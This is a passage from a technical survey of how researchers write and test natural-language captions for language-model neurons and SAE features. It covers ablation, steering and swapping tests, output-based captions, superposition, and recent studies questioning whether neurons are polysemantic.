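All the tests so far measure a neuron's activation, so even a perfect score shows only that the caption describes what makes the neuron fire. The neuron's effect on the rest of the language model also depends on its output weights, a vector that the model multiplies by the activation and adds to the residual stream. Training doesn't have to make these match the input weights, which determine the activation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature (the paper's word for a neuron or an SAE feature) that fires on phrases about bidding and competition but makes the word "war" more likely, in several languages. A caption about bidding would accurately describe what activates the feature but wouldn't let a reader infer its effect.

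### Ablation, steering and swapping

Besides ablation and steering, researchers can swap a neuron's activation between two inputs. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". A neuron captioned "years" has an activation of 4 on this prompt, 1 on average text, and 7 when the prompt contains 2000 instead of 2023.

| Intervention | New activation | What a changed answer would show |
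|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The answer depends on the neuron |
| Mean ablation | 1 | The answer depends on the neuron's departure from its average |
| Steering | 8, for example | The neuron can influence the answer |
| Swapping | 7 | The neuron carries the year, if the new answer is 2001 |

Zero ablation is simple, but it gives later layers an unusual value if the neuron's activation is rarely 0. Arora and colleagues therefore mainly used mean ablation to test groups of neurons. To steer the model, they multiplied a neuron's activation by a chosen factor, whereas other researchers fix it at a high value or add a constant.

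Swapping, also called an interchange intervention, gives the neuron the activation it had on a different input. It is the most demanding of these tests because it checks for a particular new answer. If the model answers "1950" after the swap, the neuron affects the output, but not in the way the caption implies.

### GPT-4's captions of GPT-2 XL neurons

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the captions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, first with new texts and then by swapping activations. For the text tests, they drew 300 captions at random from about 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8, though OpenAI had counted just over 1,000. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each caption and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and had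 GPT-3.5 judge whether it fit the caption.

The neurons fired on 64% of the texts that fit their captions (precision), and 50% of the texts on which they fired fit the captions (recall). The average F1 score was 0.56, compared with 0 when the researchers paired captions with random neurons. Within this group, captions with higher simulation scores did not have higher F1 scores (r = −0.1), but the simulation scores ranged only from 0.8 to 1, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

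Some errors had a pattern. A neuron captioned "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" fired about as strongly on words such as "major" and "enormous" as on "minor" and "tiny". Another, captioned "days of the week", also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to fire on days without "on" before them.

For the swapping test, Huang and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-2 XL performs perfectly and that depend on a concept. These included converting miles to kilometres (numbers), naming a country's capital (locations) and choosing "he" or "she" (names of people). These concepts covered about 80,000 captions, or 27% of the total. For each task, they made 256 pairs of prompts. They ran the model on one prompt while giving some neurons the activations those neurons had on the other, and counted how often the model gave the other prompt's answer. With prompts about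 Canada and France, for instance, a successful swap would make the model name Paris as the capital of Canada.

Huang and colleagues selected the neurons in three ways: at random, by caption (starting with the highest simulation scores), or by how closely the neurons' activations tracked the relevant words in the prompts. On most tasks, neurons selected by caption did no better than random ones. Neurons with captions about numbers did better than random ones, but still far worse than neurons selected by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the layer's effect. They found no task in which changing a single neuron was enough.

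They concluded that even GPT-4's most confident captions have "little to no causal efficacy". This is somewhat stronger than the swapping test supports. The smallest groups they swapped contained 1% of the neurons, but only about 0.6% of GPT-2 XL's neurons have captions that score 0.8 or more on any subject, so most of the neurons selected for one concept must usually have had captions that scored lower. Selecting neurons by activation also had an advantage, because it used words from the test prompts. Still, using these captions to choose which neurons to edit would usually have worked no better than choosing at random.

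### Similar captions, different effects

In newer models, a single neuron can have a clear effect, as with the Llama neuron that Arora and colleagues steered to change answers such as "Austin" to "Texas". They found it by its contribution to the answer and used the caption only to interpret it. Among neurons they had already found to matter, captions were a fairly good guide to the effects of steering. They sorted the 23 neurons from the question about Dallas into six groups by caption, and steering five of these groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fit the captions. Steering the sixth group, for "state", did not change the top answer. However, they chose a separate steering strength for each group, which made it easier to get changes that fit the captions.

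Other researchers also select neurons by their effects. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that steers models using sets of only 4 to 32 neurons. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text, adjusting neurons selected for their effects improves performance more than adjusting random ones. These results show that small groups of neurons can control some behaviour, but not that captions would have identified those groups.

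Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), writing in *Circuits Updates*, described two features that had nearly interchangeable descriptions but different effects. The Anthropic researchers asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features from a cross-layer transcoder (a relative of the SAE) were active on the word "green" in similar layers. They had similar top-activating examples, and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature fed into later features for hex codes, the strings of digits and letters that specify colours in software. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

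They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. In the table, a perfect ranking scores 0 and guessing would score 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 0.457 |
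| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top-activating examples, the basis of most captions, were hardly better than guessing. Goel and colleagues call this work preliminary, and they deliberately chose features that look alike, so the examples may be more useful in ordinary cases. But even a description that included the promoted tokens left out most of what determined the effect.

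*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such failures. A simplified version of the argument uses two neurons, A and B, that always have the same activation on natural text. The model's output might equal A, B or 3B − 2A. These rules give the same output on all natural text. For example, if both activations are 2, all three give 2. Setting A to zero while B stays at 2 gives 0 under the first rule, 2 under the second and 6 under the third. Activations on natural text therefore can't show whether setting A to zero would lower the output, leave it unchanged or raise it.

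Researchers with access to the model can avoid this problem by computing the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Guo and colleagues did this for SAE features in four models. When ablating a feature had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97% of cases. A statistical model fitted to natural activations was right in only 17 to 35%. This is worse than a coin toss, probably in part because the statistical model used only the last token and so predicted no change for features that fired earlier. They did not test captions, but a caption based on top-activating examples relies on the same kind of evidence as the statistical model.

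### Captions based on outputs

A caption can also describe what a neuron promotes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of finding this out. The first, VocabProj, needs only the model's weights. It computes

w = W_U · LayerNorm(v)

where v is the neuron's output vector, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each token. The highest entries of w belong to the tokens that the neuron directly promotes, and the lowest to those it suppresses. The second method, TokenChange, fixes the activation at a high value while the model reads 32 short passages, and records which tokens' scores change most on average. In both cases, GPT-4o mini writes a caption from the resulting list of tokens.

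They tested the captions on both sides. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that fit the caption and five that didn't, and the caption passed if the first five produced a higher average activation. For the output test, they steered the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think that", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then read the caption and chose which of the three sets of texts it matched, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives the percentage of captions that passed, for neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and for SAE features from the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B:

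| Basis of the caption | Llama, input | Llama, output | Gemma, input | Gemma, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples | 85.6 | 36.9 | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| Same, best of many captions (Choi and colleagues) | 89.8 | 39.0 | – | – |
| VocabProj | 71.2 | 45.8 | 50.1 | 56.5 |
| TokenChange | 74.0 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 54.9 |
| One caption from all the evidence | 86.2 | 41.8 | 66.6 | 64.9 |
| Three captions joined together | 84.9 | 44.6 | 57.7 | 66.9 |

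Captions based on inputs beat those based on outputs on the input test, and the reverse held on the output test. SAE features from another Llama model were a partial exception, since captions based on top-activating examples beat VocabProj on both tests. Combining the sources clearly helped with Gemma's SAE features. For Llama's neurons, a combined caption did reasonably well on both tests but did not beat the best single source on either.

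The neurons' output scores are also low. Even the best captions matched the steered text only 46% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The captions may be poor, or one neuron may change the text too little for the judge to notice. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy, and got similarly low scores for SAE features in the same kind of layer.

Captions based on top-activating examples agreed with captions from VocabProj for 41 of 100 SAE features. For 23, the two captions described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23 the VocabProj caption was a more general version of the one based on examples. The remaining 13 pairs had no clear connection.

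Output captions can also help find inputs that activate "dead" SAE features, which never fire on the dataset used to caption them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used the promoted and suppressed tokens to write new prompts for dead features, and activated 62% of those in the residual stream. Most of the successful prompts contained only one ordinary token after the marker that starts a text. But both methods depend on the model's vocabulary, so they work poorly for neurons whose role is hard to put into words, such as tracking a token's position.

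Another test directly measures how often the captioned concept appears in the steered text. *FADE* (2025) gives a score of 0 if amplifying a feature never makes the concept more common in the model's output, and 1 if some level of amplification produces it in every continuation.

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses a neuron's input and output weights to find several directions within the neuron, each tied to a small set of tokens. A language model captions each direction from its tokens and some activating examples, then combines the captions into a description of the neuron. In direct comparisons, these descriptions won two to three times as often as either Choi and colleagues' captions or captions that combined activating examples with VocabProj. The directions also allow finer ablation, since removing one from the input weights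 can stop the neuron from responding to one concept while leaving its responses to others intact.

### SAEExplainer

He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, train an explainer that reads an SAE feature's direction instead of text that activates it. The direction is the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active, so it is information about the output side. The program inserts this vector into the explainer's own residual stream, at a placeholder in the prompt. The explainer is a version of the model under study, which ensures that the vectors have the same length. Training has three steps:

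1. The explainer learns to imitate existing captions from Neuronpedia.
2. It writes several captions for each new feature. Another model writes texts to fit each caption, and the caption's score is the highest activation that any of these texts produces.
3. The explainer learns to prefer a high-scoring caption to a lower-scoring one, through a method called direct preference optimization. Steps 2 and 3 then repeat with the improved explainer.

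He and colleagues compared SAEExplainer's captions with others on Neuronpedia, including some by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested two layers from each of three models. SAEExplainer had the best score in five of the six layers on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test, and in five of six on their output test. In one Llama layer, the first round of preference training raised the input score by 20 percentage points and the output score by 5. A smaller output gain is to be expected, because the training rewards only captions that lead to activating texts and so can improve the output score only indirectly.

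The output scores also fell in the later layers of one Gemma model and were lowest about 90% of the way through, while the input scores stayed above 80%. A caption can therefore become more useful for activating a feature without becoming equally useful for predicting the feature's effects. The reward may also favour captions that are too narrow, because one strongly activating text is enough for a high score.

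### Deleting neurons that detect text

In vision models, researchers have used captions to choose which neurons to delete. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, the paper that introduced MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues deliberately trained a flawed classifier. They used 1,000 photographs from each of ten classes, and half of the photographs had the name of the correct class written in the corner. The test photographs had random, usually wrong, class names. The classifier reached 69.9% accuracy on photographs without misleading text but only 58.8% on the test photographs with random names.

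MILAN captioned 1,024 neurons, and 300 of the captions contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers ranked these 300 neurons by how much removing each one lowered accuracy on ordinary validation images, then deleted them one at a time, starting with the least important. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading photographs had risen by 4.9 percentage points, a little under half of the gap. When they applied the same procedure to all neurons, regardless of caption, accuracy rose by less than 1 point, so the captions helped them choose which neurons to delete beyond what the ranking alone provided.

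However, the researchers used the misleading photographs to decide when to stop deleting. Without that information, the gain was 3.1 points, or about 31 of the 1,000 test photographs. The experiment also involved only one network, and the researchers already knew to look for its flaw.

Hernandez and colleagues also deleted neurons from an ordinary classifier, choosing them by the wording of their captions. Deleting neurons whose captions contained many adjectives or prepositions reduced accuracy faster than deleting random neurons. Deleting neurons whose captions combined very different words reduced accuracy less than random deletion. But neurons with many adjectives in their captions were most common in early layers, and those with very different words were most common in late layers, so some of the difference may come from the neurons' layer rather than from what they detect.

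### When changing a neuron has no effect

If ablating a neuron changes nothing, other neurons may have the same function. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever the evidence for it exceeds 3, and three neurons each contribute 2. Ablating any one of them leaves 4, so the answer stays the same even though it depends on the three together. Ablating two would leave only 2 and change the answer.

Later layers can also adjust to a missing activation, which researchers call self-repair. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured this in the half of CLIP that processes images. Neurons there have almost no direct effect on the output. Most of their influence passes through later attention heads, which collect information from different patches of the image. For an image I, the second-order effect of a neuron is

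φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aᵢʰ(I) · (P Wʰ w)

where pᵢ is the neuron's activation on patch i, aᵢʰ is the attention that head h gives to that patch, and w is the neuron's output vector. Wʰ and P are the fixed weights of the head and of CLIP's last step. The sum runs over all patches and all later heads.

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the activations of every neuron in layer 9 of CLIP with their averages, and the model's accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3%. When they replaced only the neurons' second-order effects with averages, accuracy was 29.6%. The first change did less damage even though it affects every route to the output. They attribute this to self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a change. Later layers can't compensate in the second experiment because it alters the neurons' contributions only when they reach the output.

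They also found that each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images, so an average over random images could hide an effect that is large on those few images. The effect also depends on the task. The hex-code feature had no effect on the question about grass, but it changed the answer to a different question.

Second-order effects can also be used to caption neurons. Each neuron's effects mostly point in one direction in CLIP's shared space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could write that direction as a weighted sum of words. The words for one neuron included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". They then used such words to predict CLIP's mistakes, by generating images that combined an object from one class with things linked to another class through the neurons. On average, 22.7 of 100 images of dogs made CLIP choose "deer" over "dog", compared with 0.3 when the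 words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the average was between 5.3 and 8. These rates are low, but they are evidence of how the neurons contribute to CLIP's decisions, which ablation would have largely missed.

### When steering goes too far

A large enough steering change can disrupt a model even if the caption is wrong. If a neuron's activation normally stays between 0 and 6, setting it to 60 gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) describes an SAE feature that fires on "primary". Steering it had no meaningful effect on the text until the strength was high, when the model repeated "school", as if completing "primary school". Steering features that strongly promote particular output tokens produced more fluent and coherent text.

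Gur-Arieh and colleagues limited this problem by choosing steering strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities by a fixed amount. Their judge also had to distinguish the feature's texts from those produced by steering other features, so general disruption alone would not be enough to pass. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) compares steering in the chosen direction with steering by the same amount in a random direction. If both have the same effect, the chosen direction isn't special. But a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction the model uses, so it may have little effect. Steering another feature that is active on similar text would be a stricter control.

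It is hard to tell how far a change goes beyond the normal range. Guo and colleagues calculated that almost all of a typical steering change was in directions in which the observed activations did not vary. But they compared each change with activations from at most eleven prompts, which can vary in only ten directions out of thousands, so almost any change would have given this result.

Swapping keeps each activation within its normal range, because the new value comes from a real input. The combination of activations can still be abnormal. In the years example, one neuron would have its activation for 2000 while thousands of others kept theirs for 2023. Swapping more neurons at once reduces this mismatch, but the result then applies to the group rather than to the captioned neuron.

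## Whether one caption can describe a neuron

Most captions name a single thing, but many neurons seem to respond to several. For this reason, much of the field switched from captioning neurons to captioning SAE features. In several 2026 studies, researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early, and that most neurons in recent models have one main role.

### Superposition

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the image network Inception V1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in a small language model, which responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to fetch web pages).

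The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network with more concepts than neurons encodes each concept as a combination of neurons. In an invented layer of four neurons, each pair could encode one concept:

| Concept | Neurons that fire |
|---|---|
| Cat faces | 1 and 2 |
| Car fronts | 1 and 3 |
| Korean text | 1 and 4 |
| Citations | 2 and 3 |
| Dialogue | 2 and 4 |
| HTTP requests | 3 and 4 |

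Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise. A later layer can detect cat faces by adding the activations of neurons 1 and 2, subtracting 1, and replacing any negative result with 0. This gives 1 for a cat face and 0 for each of the other five concepts. Four neurons can therefore encode six concepts. But neuron 1 fires on cat faces, car fronts and Korean text, so an accurate caption would have to list all three.

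The scheme becomes ambiguous when concepts occur together. A cat face and an HTTP request together make all four neurons fire, and so do a car front and a line of dialogue. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are present at once. In earlier experiments with toy models, Anthropic researchers showed that it can arise during training under this condition.

If the hypothesis is right, a better explainer can't improve the captions of neurons much. The network could have paired concepts differently and worked just as well, so there is no reason for the concepts that share a neuron to have anything in common.

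A neuron can be polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, so features could not be represented by combinations of active neurons, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The text has four equally common topics, A to D, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's word with certainty when it fires and otherwise gives the other three words equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always divides the probability equally between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Since training lowers the loss, it favours the neuron that fires on two topics.

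### Why researchers turned to SAE features

In the four-neuron example, an ideal SAE would learn six directions, one for each pair of neurons, and each direction would get its own caption. The language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* had one layer of 512 neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on the neurons' activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. They argued that its typical feature was interpretable.

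The neurons did much worse. In a blind rating, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Nick Cammarata recalls this result in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He also recalls that the captioning project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Superposition offered an explanation for both results, so it made sense to look for better units than neurons.

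SAE features also have problems. Arora and colleagues note that a feature for a broad concept may split into several narrower ones, or fail to fire where a more specific feature fires instead. Researchers who want to follow a model through training also need extra computation to fit an SAE to each version, whereas neurons are already part of the model.

### Circuits made of neurons

One argument for SAE features was that they gave smaller circuits. A circuit is a set of components that accounts for some behaviour, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". To test one, Arora and colleagues kept the circuit, replaced every other activation with its average, and computed

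faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here m is the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one, M is the whole model, C is the circuit alone, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. If m is 5 for the whole model, 1 with everything replaced and 4.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. Replacing only the circuit should also remove most of the preference for the correct verb.

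Earlier comparisons had measured what a layer adds to the residual stream. Each number in that output is a mixture of all the layer's neurons, so these studies had not tested the individual neurons that captions describe. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. RelP, a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's contribution, closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

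This removes one reason to prefer SAE features, but the neurons in a small circuit can still be polysemantic. The sentences in this test followed four templates. A neuron that helps choose between "has" and "have" in all of them could do something unrelated in a recipe or a legal contract.

### Neurons that grow by generalization

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, published his essay in October 2026 and calls it a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers, himself included, misread the classic examples of superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in Inception V1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They thought the network stored "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read out. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

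He also retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts to share them (superposition), neurons in the smallest networks should have mixed unrelated concepts the most. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several. This is good evidence against superposition in these networks, but they are image classifiers, and language models have far more to encode.

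Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually extends to things close to those it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. A caption can at least explain this kind of mixture, but it couldn't explain one in which the concepts shared a neuron by accident.

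Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. These figures come from preliminary audits, and he warns against treating them as precise.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with two unrelated roles can count as two poles with one main role each. The Llama neuron that activates positively on the eastern Sierra and negatively on Puget Sound is a mild example. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 90% of poles having one main role would mean that 81% of neurons have one main role on each pole, and many of those neurons would still need two captions.

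### Goodfire's study

Cammarata also co-wrote a more technical study from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. The paper describes three ways neurons could have been poor units of analysis. Single neurons might rarely have an identifiable role, they might respond strongly to too many different things for a short description, or their activations might be impossible to predict from a description.

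The researchers first removed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations on each token, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, that increase would lower the probability the model typically gives the correct next token by about 6% of its value. They also report that a neuron has most of its influence when its activation is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A caption that ignores weak activations may therefore miss little of what a neuron does.

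inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that Goodfire left one expert alone, the one that is active on every token. Counting its neurons too, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

The same critique extends the test to 23 open models. Within each of four families of standard models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model could therefore involve about 286,000 captions. That makes captions harder to use, but each of those neurons could still have a simple description.

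The router may also make neurons look simpler than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends similar tokens to the same expert. A neuron that receives only text about chemistry will have top-activating examples about chemistry, whatever it computes. This may matter less in Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends less on the token, but inneratom-ai has not yet checked this.

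Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's activations by circuit, tracing which earlier neurons caused each activation and which later neurons used it. Activations with similar causes and uses belong to one mode, even if the texts have different subjects. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their effect. Most of the others had only a few. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

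**Captions.** Research agents then experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A judge model predicted from the description whether a neuron would fire in a passage. It was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text.
- The judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of the ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that accurate predictions could have repaired.
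- A model used the description to write new texts, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 73% is the most informative of these results because it gives more weight to errors that affect the model's loss. A correlation would penalize an error equally whether or not later layers used the activation. Suppose that ablating a neuron raises the loss by 0.10, and that perfect predictions of its strong activations would reverse 0.08 of that increase. The simulated activations would then reverse about 0.058. However, the description only has to predict when and how strongly the neuron fires. The neuron's real output weights determine what that firing does to later layers, so the description could score well without mentioning this effect.

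The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text seldom reveals that a description is too broad, and omitting a rare mode barely lowers the score. If half the test passages activate the neuron and 5% of those belong to a mode that the description omits, accuracy falls by at most 2.5 percentage points. The record-breaking texts have a similar weakness, since a text about Colorado could set a record without revealing the tornado mode.

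All three results also depend on which texts the researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most useful in unfamiliar situations, where a model may do something unexpected, and suggests repeating the tests on gibberish, system prompts, attempts to break a model's safety training, and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself. Results on these texts might differ, since Bolukbasi and colleagues' neuron seemed to detect song questions in one collection and dates in another.

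### What a neuron adds to the output

A neuron always adds the same output vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Even a neuron with ten unrelated triggers can therefore push the model in only two directions, one for positive activations and one for negative. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked whether these contributions mix unrelated concepts.

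One of their neurons, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, activates when the model needs to name the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron helps the model produce "John". The caption from Choi and colleagues' system doesn't mention John. The system described when neurons activate, and someone who looked only at the subjects of those texts could easily miss that the same name comes next.

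Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, although researchers had suspected that a vector's meaning changes from layer to layer. They confirmed another concern, that models spread each fact over many neurons, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so captions could still help to explain how the model recalled it.

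The 1% figure applies to individual cases, so it would not count a neuron that contributes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. It is also little evidence of how well an activation identifies the subject of a text. A reader can't tell from a high activation of the John neuron whether a text is about password cracking or Bible study. This matters to anyone who wants to use neurons as detectors, as Shone and Dunlap did in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026).

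### Several captions for one neuron

NeuronScope, which Liu and colleagues published in January 2026, writes several captions for each neuron in four steps:

1. A hypothesis agent reads the neuron's top-activating passages and writes a long explanation that keeps every plausible cue.
2. A decomposition agent breaks this explanation into single conditions, each specific enough for a test to prove it wrong.
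3. A clustering agent converts the conditions into embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
4. A refinement agent writes a caption for each group, sees how well it predicts activations, and revises it. The scores level off after about five rounds.

Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models. The table gives the range of the layer averages:

| Model | Concepts per neuron | Score before refinement | Score after |
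|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Refinement improved scores in every layer, but both columns come from systems that write several captions. The gain therefore comes from the feedback and doesn't show how much it helps to have more than one caption.

The number of concepts found for a neuron depends heavily on the procedure. An agent that keeps every plausible cue will produce many conditions, and the clustering settings determine how many groups those conditions form. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a neuron's conditions divide into causation and uses of prepositions. The phrase "because of" would fit both, so the two groups may not be separate meanings.

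### What counts as one concept

NeuronScope finds about five concepts per neuron in Llama, while Shone and Dunlap hardly ever find a neuron contributing two unrelated ones at once. These results are compatible because NeuronScope groups descriptions of what activates a neuron, while Shone and Dunlap look at what the neuron adds. NeuronScope would probably put password crackers and Gospels in different groups, although the neuron adds "John" in both cases. Goodfire's modes take into account both what activates a neuron and what it adds, so the John neuron could have one mode or two, depending on whether the same earlier neurons activate it on both subjects.

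Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as a single concept. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that whether a neuron is polysemantic can depend on this. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which could be one concept or two, and doesn't think much depends on the answer. But it does matter for writing captions. The short caption "the name John comes next" covers both of the John neuron's triggers, while a list of subjects would have to include both passwords and the Gospels, and would still miss other people called John.

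But not every mixture has a hidden theme, and a clever explainer can invent one for almost any list. A unifying caption is convincing only if it predicts something new. For the John neuron, researchers could try prompts where the next word should be the "John" of John Lennon or John Locke, and prompts about passwords and the Bible where the next word is not "John". If the neuron promotes "John" in the first set and stays inactive in the second, the unifying caption is better than the list.

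### Weak activations and better explainers

The number of concepts a neuron responds to also depends on the activation threshold researchers use. Cammarata describes a neuron in Qwen3-32B that responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Lowering the threshold therefore takes the count from one subject to several, though they are clearly related. Other neurons respond to less closely related subjects at lower activations. Thompson and colleagues' "example" neuron in Pythia, for instance, activated moderately on many unrelated prompts.

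Goodfire's ablation results suggest that ignoring weak activations is reasonable when the aim is to explain most of a language model's behaviour. They fit poorly with Oikarinen and Weng's results for ResNet-50, where the top 10% of a neuron's activations accounted for only 31% of its effect. The results may differ because ResNet-50 is an image model, or because the two studies measured effects differently. Even the top 3% of a neuron's activations would include 300 million tokens in a corpus of 10 billion, and the 20 top passages given to an explainer would contain almost none of them.

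Better explainers account for some of the change since 2023. When Cammarata examined "unrelated jobs" of the *Titanic* neuron, he found that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. His tool had missed this because it used only the text before each activation. Goodfire's agents could also run experiments, whereas OpenAI's explainer worked mainly from a handful of excerpts.

But the models changed as well. The score of 0 out of 14 came from a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and OpenAI's low scores came from GPT-2 XL. Cammarata's image networks became far easier to interpret when only the architecture changed, which suggests that neurons in older models really were harder to interpret. To find out how much each change contributed, researchers could run Goodfire's agents on the one-layer model and give neurons from Qwen3 to a blind rater with the 2023 rubric. inneratom-ai has announced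 a labelling study to test Cammarata's figure of 90%.

### Superposition outside the neurons

Some researchers still treat neurons as polysemantic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), of Anthropic, write in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that each neuron contributes to several features of a computation, in ways that depend on the context. They published this in August, before the studies by Goodfire and the Anthropic fellows.

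Both sides could be partly right if superposition occurs in one part of the model and not in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in well-trained models that are close to full capacity. The residual stream needs compression more because every layer shares it. In Llama-3.1-8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Superposition everywhere would also cause too much interference between concepts, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites as evidence a method for splitting a model's weights into components, which found fewer active components than neurons in the neuron layers.

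Superposition in the residual stream would leave individual neurons describable but make the connections between them hard to read. The direct connection between two neurons is the dot product of the vector the earlier one writes and the vector the later one reads. In a stream of only two numbers, a neuron that writes (0.6, 0.8) has a connection of 0.6 to a neuron that reads (1, 0), even if the two never fire on the same text. Turner and colleagues call a connection an interference weight if it is useless or harmful to the model and arises because components have to share the stream. Suppose the two neurons are accurately captioned "Colorado" and "passwords". Someone reading the weights might conclude that the model uses information about Colorado to process passwords, and would have to check the activations on real text to find out that it doesn't.

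## Concepts that the model's outputs do not show

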